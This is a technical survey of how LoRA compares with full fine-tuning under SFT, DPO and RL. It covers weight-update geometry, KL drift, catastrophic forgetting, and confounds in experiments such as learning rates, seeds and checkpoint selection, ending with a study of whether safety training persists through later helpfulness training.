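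No one seems to have published a search for intruder dimensions after DPO with LoRA. They are probably weaker than after SFT. An update can't raise any singular value of a matrix by more than the update's own largest singular value, so a small update can't turn an unimportant direction into a leading one. DPO's low learning rates tend to keep its updates small. In the OLMo 2 model that Altaf measured, the SFT stage changed the weights by 9.8% of their size and the DPO stage by under half a percent, though these figures come from full fine-tuning. A long DPO run, or a series of adapters merged one after another, could still produce intruder dimensions. Checking would take little compute and require only the matrices from before and after training.

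### Different changes, same behaviour

Full fine-tuning with DPO seems to make sparse, full-rank changes, and LoRA makes dense, low-rank ones. They can still work equally well. A weight matrix affects the rest of the model only through its output, so two changes are equivalent if they alter the output in the same way for the inputs that occur. Suppose the input to a 2 by 2 matrix is always $(1,1)$, and consider these two changes:

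$$\Delta_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first is sparse and has full rank, while the second is dense and has rank 1. Both add $(0.1, 0.1)$ to the output.

Preference training leaves much of this freedom. In Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, each preference pair places one condition on the weights, that $\Phi_i \cdot \Delta\theta$ should be large enough. Even a large preference dataset, such as the offline one for Apertus 1.5, has far fewer pairs than the number of trainable parameters in a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, so many different weight changes usually satisfy all the conditions. Full fine-tuning and LoRA would find different ones because they start from different parameters and take different steps.

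Trained models also show that very different updates can teach the same task. Altaf's two ordinary DPO runs used different random seeds and data samples. Both resulting models ranked held-out pairs better than chance, although their updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.084. The RL models in Wu and colleagues' study were good at the same mathematics problems even though their updates were nearly unrelated.

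LoRA therefore doesn't have to reproduce the change that full fine-tuning would make. It probably couldn't do so closely, because the weak directions together make up most of the size of a full update. Matching only the singular values of a full update isn't enough either. Altaf took the singular values of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's real post-training update, combined them with random directions, and added the result to the model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to 5.8%.

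The choice between $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ matters for other inputs. For the input $(1,-1)$, $\Delta_1$ adds $(0.1,-0.1)$ to the output and $\Delta_2$ adds nothing. Two models that respond alike to the training prompts may therefore differ on other prompts, including those the original model handled well.

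## Which choice keeps the model close to its starting point?

The objective and the source of the training responses seem to keep a model close to its starting point more reliably than LoRA does. In the most direct comparison, switching from SFT to RL prevented 14 to 15 points of forgetting, while switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA prevented about one. LoRA often reduces drift, but low rank doesn't guarantee it, and a lower learning rate can have much the same effect.

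### Why drift matters

Fine-tuning can damage skills that the training data doesn't cover, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered scores on general capabilities by an average of 33.2 points. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acknowledged 99.6% of non-food queries before SFT on nutrition, but only 10.7% afterwards.

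Drift is also a problem when the reward comes from a reward model, which is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) report this effect in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, a study of RLHF with LoRA. Win rates were highest when the KL divergence from the reference model was between about 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and fell at larger divergences. When the policy was rewarded for moving away from the reference model, even the reward model's score stopped rising once the divergence passed about 0.16.

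A model has to change to learn anything, so staying close to its starting point is useful only if it still learns the new task. Comparing how much two models forgot is fair only if they learned that task equally well.

### Three restraints

A KL penalty restrains the policy's probabilities directly. RLHF usually includes one, but it can be added to other objectives. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a well-chosen KL term in SFT greatly reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. DPO's reference model is a looser restraint, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios.

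On-policy data limits how far the policy moves by restricting which responses it learns from. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.4. RL that rewards any correct answer can reach perfect accuracy by raising the two probabilities in proportion, to 0.67 and 0.33. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.51. SFT on a dataset that always gives the second answer would push that answer's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 1.61, about three times as large for the same accuracy.

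LoRA limits how many input directions a change to the weights can affect. This protects an old skill only if the skill uses different directions from the new task. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues from experiments on image classification that rank affects forgetting mainly when tasks use similar directions.

### A low-rank change can be large

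Rank counts the directions in which a matrix changes, not how far it changes. Take a model that is choosing between two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Let the input to its last matrix be $(1,0)$, and add a rank-1 change of size $c$:

$$\Delta W = c\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

This adds $c$ to the first token's score and subtracts $c$ from the second's. With $c = 0.1$, the first token's probability rises to 0.55. With $c = 5$, it rises to 0.99995, though the rank is still 1. Multiplying every weight in the matrix by 1.001 can be a full-rank change, but it hardly affects the output.

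A limit on drift therefore has to include a limit on size. If no token's score changes by more than $\delta$, no token's log-probability changes by more than $2\delta$, because the normalising term also moves by at most $\delta$. For a change to the last matrix alone, this gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le 2\delta \le 2\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2\, \lVert x \rVert$$

for each token, where $x$ is the input vector and $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the change. The rank doesn't appear. For changes to earlier layers, the limit also depends on how much the later layers amplify them.

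In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) shrank the weight changes after SFT without changing their rank. This often recovered general ability while keeping much of the gain on the new task, which is evidence that the size of the changes affects forgetting. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) reached a similar conclusion by theory in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. In their simplified model of attention, a low-rank change causes forgetting once its norm, or the number of layers, passes a threshold.

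Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive a bound that does include the rank. For a matrix with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs, it is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\lVert B_0\rVert_2 \lVert \Delta A\rVert_2 + \lVert A_0\rVert_2 \lVert \Delta B\rVert_2\big)$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting values. The proof assumes a single layer with yes-or-no outputs, random inputs, plain gradient descent, bounded gradients and changes small enough for a first-order approximation. It also assumes that both $A$ and $B$ start with random values, whereas LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero. The limit on size comes from the learning rate, the number of steps and the bound on the gradients.

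The bound on $\mu$ holds without the factor $\sqrt{r}$, which Rottman and colleagues see as the key to how LoRA restrains the policy. The factor enters their proof through an unnecessarily loose inequality. Without it, rank affects the bound only through the size of the starting matrices, which the final version represents by $(2\sqrt r + \sqrt d + \sqrt k)^2$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this term grows by only 30% between ranks 4 and 128. They present the theorem as intuition, not as a prediction for real models, but it only weakly supports that intuition.

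### LoRA in place of a KL penalty

Sun and colleagues were the first to test whether LoRA can replace the KL penalty in RLHF. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, updating only rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, or about 0.2% of the parameters. This took two A100 chips instead of the eight needed for full fine-tuning. They started from the public supervised model of AlpacaFarm, a research platform for RLHF, and used AlpacaFarm's reward model. Language models judged the responses to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

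| Model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | Correct facts (%) | Facts per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 37.0 | 39.7 | 19.3 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | yes | 46.7 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| PPO, LoRA | yes | 47.5 | 39.4 | 26.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | no | 48.2 | 38.4 | 33.9 |

The two columns on facts come from a separate test, in which the models wrote short biographies of 183 people. Full fine-tuning lowered the share of correct facts by 5.2 points, but LoRA lowered it by at most 1.3 with these settings. Longer responses contain more chances for error, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, since LoRA without the penalty wrote almost as many facts per response as full fine-tuning.

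After 180 steps without the penalty, the KL divergence was about six times as large as with the standard penalty, so LoRA alone didn't keep the policy close to its starting point. The extra drift didn't lower the win rate, at least in runs of this length.

The experiment can't show that LoRA made the penalty unnecessary, because Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without a penalty. The fully fine-tuned model in the table was AlpacaFarm's public checkpoint, which also had less training, the equivalent of 40 steps in Sun and colleagues' set-up, compared with 100 for the LoRA models.

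In 2026, Rottman and colleagues ran the missing comparison, using GRPO to train the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems. They tested full fine-tuning and rank-16 LoRA, each with and without a KL penalty. The KL divergence was at least ten times smaller in both LoRA runs than in the corresponding full fine-tuning runs, while the penalty made only a modest difference. Under full fine-tuning, the reward dropped to zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it. Under LoRA, the reward ended just below 4.0 either way.

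This is the best evidence that LoRA can substitute for a KL penalty, but the learning rate may explain the result. All four runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, close to the rate at which Miahi and Belilovsky found that full fine-tuning with GRPO became unstable. By the tenfold rule, the same rate is low for LoRA. Full fine-tuning might not have collapsed at a lower rate, and LoRA might have drifted further at a higher rate. The study also used one random seed and only 300 steps.

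Rottman and colleagues also varied the rank from 4 to 128 on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Divergence grew with rank on all three, and was roughly ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. The 30% growth in their theoretical bound is much too small to explain this, but the scaling factor might. Developers often raise $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, which keeps $\alpha/r$ constant and makes the early change to $W$ larger at higher ranks. The paper doesn't give $\alpha$, so the effect of rank could be partly an effect of step size.

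Removing the penalty hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. Averaged over ranks, scores changed by −0.04 points for Qwen, +0.20 for Llama and +1.49 for Gemma. The paper gives no scores for the untrained models, so it's unclear how much they learned while staying close to their starting points. Skipping the reference model saved about 5 to 11% of the time. The paper's text reports 7 to 20%, but those figures match the savings in minutes.

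### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. They trained on code and on mathematics, using either question-and-answer data or up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The first number in each table cell is accuracy on the new subject (HumanEval for code, GSM8K for mathematics). The second is average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, which measures what the model retained.

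| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions, 4 epochs | 35.8 / 65.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 47.0 / 51.2 |
| Code text, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 / 63.5 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 26.3 / 54.5 |
| Mathematics questions, 4 epochs | 58.0 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 64.2 / 59.0 |
| Mathematics text, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 / 63.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 29.3 / 61.8 |

LoRA's advantage is clearest on code questions. Rank-256 LoRA reached 49.8% in four epochs and retained 63.1%. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to match that 49.8%, and by then it retained only 44.6%. Weight decay and dropout in the attention layers, two standard ways to limit overfitting, didn't reproduce this benefit.

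On the other datasets, LoRA mostly forgot less because it learned less. After training on 4 billion tokens of code text, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on code and 59.9% on retention, close to rank-256 LoRA's results after 20 billion tokens. After training on mathematics text, full fine-tuning scored 9 points higher on mathematics than rank-256 LoRA and forgot no more.

A newer experiment shows the same trade-off in a more extreme form. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

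Studies disagree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the new task equally well. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it did, but that it forgot more when they raised the learning rate far enough to create many intruder dimensions. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the two methods learned almost the same number of new answers on four question sets and forgot similar numbers of old ones. On medical questions, for instance, LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286, while full fine-tuning learned 191 and forgot 264.

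LoRA can also cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning while teaching the model less. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by 1.9 points in one version of the experiment and 4.7 in another. LoRA caused a larger drop, 6.0 points in one comparison, and the model learned less about the guidelines.

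All these studies used fixed text for training, not preferences or rewards. They show that LoRA reduces forgetting in some supervised settings, particularly when it also limits learning, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

### On-policy data and KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal make the main case that on-policy training is what limits forgetting in *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their old skills, while the SFT models lost many. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

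They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either objective. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The most thorough test used a small image network, trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were equally accurate. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for three measures of weight change. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

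Even a correlation this strong could arise because both quantities grow during training. Two further tests suggest that the learned distribution matters more than the loss. On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off as RL.

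RL differs from SFT in using the model's own responses and in learning from bad responses as well as good ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the science questions:

| | Good responses only | Good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed responses from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO |
| **The model's own responses** | Reinforce, with a reward of 1 or 0 | GRPO |

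Reinforce, a simple policy-gradient method, retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than the use of bad examples. Since SimPO is a preference objective, its result suggests that learning from preference pairs doesn't protect a model's old skills when other models wrote the responses. DPO might do better because it uses a reference model, which SimPO lacks.

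*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's benefit mainly to on-policy data, not to KL regularisation or advantage estimation. It suggests that responses sampled at the start of each epoch may be recent enough to provide this benefit, which would favour semi-online preference training over training on a fixed dataset.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training finds the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model, but only under strict conditions. The reward must be 0 or 1, the model must be able to represent a perfect policy, and each update must be solved almost exactly. The set of possible policies must also have a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. The theorem measures closeness by $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, was the best predictor of forgetting, although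 both predicted it well on the digit task.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL divergence didn't fully predict forgetting in the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it may not be the whole explanation either. RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

### The learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the on-policy explanation. They argue that researchers usually choose the SFT settings that score highest on the new task, and that slightly less aggressive settings cause far less forgetting. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was learning to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points and reduced forgetting on old tasks by 9.27 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found SFT settings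 that matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method. In SDFT, the model generates a response and then learns from the token probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that is given the example answer. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, SFT gained 34.6 points on science questions and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2.

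On-policy training still helped on harder material. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost only 5.4. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT could gain 7.3 and SDFT 18.5. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data therefore does seem to help keep the model close to its starting point, but earlier comparisons probably exaggerated its advantage over well-tuned SFT.

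The same criticism may apply to comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues chose learning rates for performance on the new subject, so the fully fine-tuned model might have kept more of its old skills at a lower rate.

### Varying both choices together

Huang and colleagues compare the two choices most directly. They trained two models on mathematics and on medicine, using SFT and GRPO, each with full fine-tuning and with rank-8 LoRA. The table, recalculated from the reported scores, shows the change in points on general tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning.

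| Model and subject | SFT, full | SFT, LoRA | GRPO, full | GRPO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | −12.7 | −7.8 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medicine | −12.6 | −10.9 | −3.8 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | −13.2 | −16.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medicine | −27.0 | −25.0 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Average | −16.4 | −15.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Switching from SFT to GRPO reduced the average loss by about 15 points under full fine-tuning and 14 under LoRA. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA reduced it by 1.3 points under SFT and 0.2 under GRPO. On mathematics, Qwen gained 12.3 points with full GRPO and 11.6 with LoRA GRPO, but only 7.2 with LoRA SFT, so GRPO's advantage didn't come only from learning less. For Llama, LoRA SFT lowered scores even on the subjects the model was being trained on.

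The table makes the loss function look more important than it is, because SFT trained on existing worked solutions while GRPO trained on the model's own responses. The general tests also had a context limit of 1,024 tokens. SFT on long reasoning may have taught the models to write answers that didn't fit, in which case some of the apparent forgetting is a change of style.

Other parameterisations differed from one another more than LoRA differed from full fine-tuning. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies each weight matrix by a trained rotation, which preserves the matrix's singular values. Under SFT on mathematics, one version of OFT raised Qwen's mathematics score by 11.6 points and lowered its general score by only 2.6, with slightly fewer trained parameters than rank-8 LoRA. PiSSA lowered the general score by 22.2 points. But the same version of OFT lowered Llama's general score by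 12.3 points, so its advantage depends on the model.

No published experiment on preference optimisation seems to have varied LoRA, DPO's reference model and the source of the preference pairs separately to compare how much each limits forgetting. Huang and colleagues didn't include a preference loss, and Joshi and colleagues list both DPO and low-rank fine-tuning as open questions. If the results from SFT and RL carry over, a developer who trains LoRA with DPO on another model's responses shouldn't count on the adapter to preserve old skills.

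## How can an experiment separate the two effects?

If a developer switches from full fine-tuning with SFT to LoRA with DPO and the model improves, either change could be the cause. A factorial design avoids this problem by training a model for every combination of the choices. Two objectives and two parameterisations give four combinations, or cells. Feng and Yang ran this two-by-two design on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

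### The two-by-two calculation

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the differences in points.

| | SFT | DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full fine-tuning** | 89.87 | 90.05 | 0.18 |
| **LoRA, rank 8** | 87.70 | 88.48 | 0.78 |
| **Gain from full fine-tuning** | 2.17 | 1.57 | |

The average effect of each choice is the mean of its two gains, and the interaction is the difference between them:

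$$\text{objective: } \frac{0.18 + 0.78}{2} = 0.48, \qquad \text{parameterisation: } \frac{2.17 + 1.57}{2} = 1.87$$

$$\text{interaction: } 0.78 - 0.18 = 2.17 - 1.57 = 0.60$$

If the interaction were zero, a developer could make the two choices separately and add up the gains. Here, DPO helped LoRA by 0.60 points more than it helped full fine-tuning. That difference is larger than DPO's average effect of 0.48 points, so the average doesn't describe the gain for either method well.

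DPO removed a smaller share of the errors under full fine-tuning (1.8%) than under LoRA (6.3%), so the interaction arises not only because the more accurate model had fewer errors left to correct.

Feng and Yang conclude that parameterisation matters more than the objective for this task. The averages support them, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

### DPO on labels

The two objectives in this experiment are nearly the same. Feng and Yang built each preference pair from a labelled example, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Because there are only two labels, their probabilities add up to 1, and the SFT loss is

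$$-\log p_{\text{correct}} = -\log \sigma(z)$$

The DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model. It is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta z)$$

with $\beta = 0.2$. If the code matches the formula, DPO here is SFT with $z$ multiplied by 0.2. Both losses teach the model the correct label, but they weight the examples differently. SFT gives an example with $z = -3$, which the model gets badly wrong, 20 times the weight of one with $z = 3$. The printed DPO loss gives it only 1.8 times the weight. Adding the reference term would change the weights again, but the model would still be learning from the same labels. Feng and Yang also point out this similarity, which probably explains why DPO without any SFT reached 89.46%. Their experiment therefore can't show how LoRA copes with preferences that labels don't already express, such as a preference for the clearer of two correct answers.

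The DPO models also had more training. The best fully fine-tuned one had nine epochs of SFT, then five of DPO at a lower learning rate than any the paper lists for SFT on this task. Extra training at a low rate might improve a model under either loss. A fairer control would continue SFT for as many steps as the DPO stage, at the same rate.

Feng and Yang chose the DPO learning rate and $\beta$ using full fine-tuning, then used the same values with LoRA. By the tenfold rule, the learning rate was probably too low for LoRA. It was also the lowest of the three they tried, so a lower one might have worked better for full fine-tuning.

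Finally, each cell has only one run. An earlier run of full fine-tuning with DPO, done during the search for settings, scored 89.75%. It started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same learning rate and $\beta$ as the run that scored 90.05%, though the two may have differed in length. If the table used 89.75% instead, DPO would have slightly lowered accuracy under full fine-tuning, and the interaction would be 0.90.

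To get a rough estimate of the noise, we can use *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which trained RoBERTa, another small model, on the same Quora task with ten random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.06 points for full fine-tuning and 0.17 for LoRA. If GPT-2 is equally stable, the interaction of 0.60 points has a standard error of about 0.25 and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. An epoch took about seven minutes, so running five seeds per cell would take less than a day on one chip.

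### Learning rates

As with the LoRA variants, comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to match a larger model's token probabilities. One version learned from every token in its own responses, and another from only the 5% on which the two models differed most. With LoRA, learning from every token scored 10.1 points higher on GSM8K at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only 5.1 points higher at half that rate. With full fine-tuning, the lead ranged from 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant, to 34 points.

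Different step sizes don't explain this. Gradient sizes varied by a factor of 15.5 between methods, but the size of Adam's updates relative to the learning rate differed by at most 2.2%. Rescaling the learning rate to match the gradients therefore wouldn't have made the comparison fair. The effect may depend on the task, since it didn't recur with LoRA on Math500. Zhu recommends reporting results for every method at every learning rate tested.

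*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows how much tuning can change a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It compares the two methods on two 400-million-parameter models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, in which every token can attend to the whole prompt, and the other was a decoder, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in GPT-2. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. With 15 seeds per condition, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on the encoder and about 2.7 on the decoder.

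The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, so the tenfold ratio between the two rates had been right. But LoRA had lost 3.4 points at its original rate, while full fine-tuning had lost only 0.2. In a new comparison at the better rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.75. That interval is well within the 2-point margin the researchers had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

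Both rates therefore need tuning, even when the ratio between them is right. LoRA may have been more sensitive here because its scaling factor was 16 at rank 16, compared with 2 at the same rank in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments.

### The training target

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also compared a decoder trained to write only a verdict with one trained to add a one-sentence reason. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

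| | Verdict only | Verdict and reason | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LoRA** | 78.7 | 82.7 | 4.0 |
| **Full fine-tuning** | 81.3 | 82.6 | 1.3 |

The interaction was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.6. The reason came after the verdict, so it could help only by changing what the model learned in training. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of the same length produced no gain, so the extra tokens alone didn't cause the effect.

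Even this interaction may be partly due to the learning rate, which the researchers didn't tune for the decoder. At half the rate, LoRA's verdict-only score rose by 1.7 points. If the other three scores stayed the same, the interaction would shrink to about 1.1 points. They didn't retrain the LoRA model with reasons at the lower rate, so the interaction's true size is unknown.

### Adapter placement

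LoRA performed worse with attention-only adapters in Thinking Machines Lab's tests, and later evidence supports this. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) changed only which matrices had adapters, keeping the training data and evaluation fixed. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP-only ones on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Placement also helps explain conflicting claims about whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites results for LLaMA 7B in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning when every matrix had an adapter, but fell short when only two attention matrices did.

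Adapter placement is a confound that is harder to notice when it changes along with the objective. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) used both SFT and GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The SFT adapters covered only attention, with $\alpha = 32$, while the GRPO adapters also covered the MLP, with $\alpha = 64$ and twice the learning rate. Since both used rank 16, doubling $\alpha$ and the learning rate made each early change to an adapted matrix about four times as large under Adam. A difference between those SFT and GRPO models therefore can't be credited to the objective alone. Thakkar and colleagues' comparison of SFT with DPO had a similar problem.

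### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Training produces many checkpoints, and some score well by luck. If researchers choose the best checkpoint using the same examples they report results on, that luck inflates the reported score. The inflation is larger for methods with less stable results.

Chen and colleagues measured this on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, with 20 runs per method. When they used separate examples to choose and report, full fine-tuning scored 79.3% and LoRA 75.1%. When they used the same examples for both, the scores were 79.6% and 77.7%, which narrowed the gap from 4.2 points to 1.9. Scores varied so much between runs that the size of this effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues note that the original LoRA paper did not make the mistake of using the same examples for both.

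Feng and Yang also reported their best results on the same 40,430 examples they used for selection. The resulting bias should be small with so many examples, but DPO's gain under full fine-tuning was also small, at 0.18 points. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) advises fixing the choice of checkpoint before testing on independent examples. Its experiments did not show clearly whether selecting a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one.

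Reporting the best of several runs creates a similar bias, particularly when some methods have more runs than others. In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) classified interview transcripts for signs of anxiety and depression. Each generative SFT configuration had 45 runs, but each combination of preference loss and adapter type had only four. If all runs came from the same normal distribution, the best of 45 would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0.

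ORPO nevertheless had the highest score, 0.380 compared with 0.340 for SFT. (The score combines precision and recall, averaged over four labels.) But that ORPO run used training data rebalanced between the labels, and the SFT runs did not. Without rebalancing, ORPO scored 0.318. Rebalancing also raised the score of DPO with QLoRA from 0.217 to 0.349.

KTO scored 0.120 in every condition. Its precision and recall match those of a model that gives every transcript the same label, so training had failed, and the result is weak evidence of how well KTO can work. Arcan also had no fully fine-tuned version of the same language model, so the study can't separate the effect of the adapters from that of the model.

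### Random seeds

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds and each cell has $n$ seeds, the standard errors are

$$\text{average effect: } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

It therefore takes four times as many runs to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect.

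Zhu had to add runs for this reason. One experiment tested whether sensitivity to the learning rate depended on which model chose the training tokens, the current one or the starting one. The estimated interaction was 3.6 points (standard error 2.8) with three to five seeds per cell and 3.8 points (standard error 1.7) with 12 seeds, which were enough to distinguish it from zero.

Zhu at first inferred an interaction because the learning rate had a significant effect with one method ($p = 0.032$) and not with the other ($p = 0.25$). That doesn't follow, because the difference between the two effects may not be significant. An experiment has to test that difference directly. The same mistake is easy to make when DPO significantly improves a LoRA model but not a fully fine-tuned one.

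### Matched data

Comparisons of SFT with RL often change the data as well as the objective. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tried to keep the data equal. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates responses, a verifier selects the correct ones, and SFT trains the model on them. Both methods used LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the same prompts and verifier. The researchers recorded their predictions before training.

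GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8.4 to 10.9 points on three sets of prompts. On two of the sets, both methods also had the same number of sampled responses. Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds, so that later responses came from a more recent policy, closed about 30% of the largest gap. The source of the responses seems to explain part of GRPO's advantage, but not most of it. The results are good evidence about the objective under LoRA, though only for one synthetic counting task with three seeds. Without full fine-tuning runs, the experiment can't show whether the advantage depends on the parameterisation.

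### When full fine-tuning doesn't fit in memory

Some alignment researchers use LoRA because they can't afford full fine-tuning, which makes it unclear whether their results apply to fully trained models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* is an example. It used 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools, such as updating a patient's medication. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table averages the rank-16 results over four models and two evaluators, with $\beta = 0.05$.

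| DPO training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |

The study measures persistence as the share of the safety gain that survives the second stage, using the model trained only for helpfulness as the baseline:

$$\frac{2.24 - 1.48}{2.39 - 1.48} \approx 0.84$$

Persistence was also 0.84 with $\beta = 0.1$. At rank 64 it was 0.80 and 0.92 for the two values of $\beta$, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on rank between 16 and 64. Full fine-tuning needed more memory than was available.

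The study extends its result to full fine-tuning by citing Thinking Machines Lab's finding that LoRA at rank 64 often performs almost identically. But those experiments used SFT and RL with tuned learning rates, and measured how well a model learned one task. They did not include DPO. They also did not test whether a second stage of training undoes the first, and two models that learn a new task equally well can still differ in how much they forget.

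LoRA could exaggerate persistence if it made the second stage too weak to undo the first. The table gives some reason to suspect a weak second stage, since helpfulness training alone didn't make the models more helpful, and after safety training it restored only 0.14 of the 0.74 points of helpfulness lost. The study acknowledges that its helpfulness training may have been ineffective. LoRA isn't necessarily the cause, because the safety stage used the same adapters and learning rate and changed the models a great deal.

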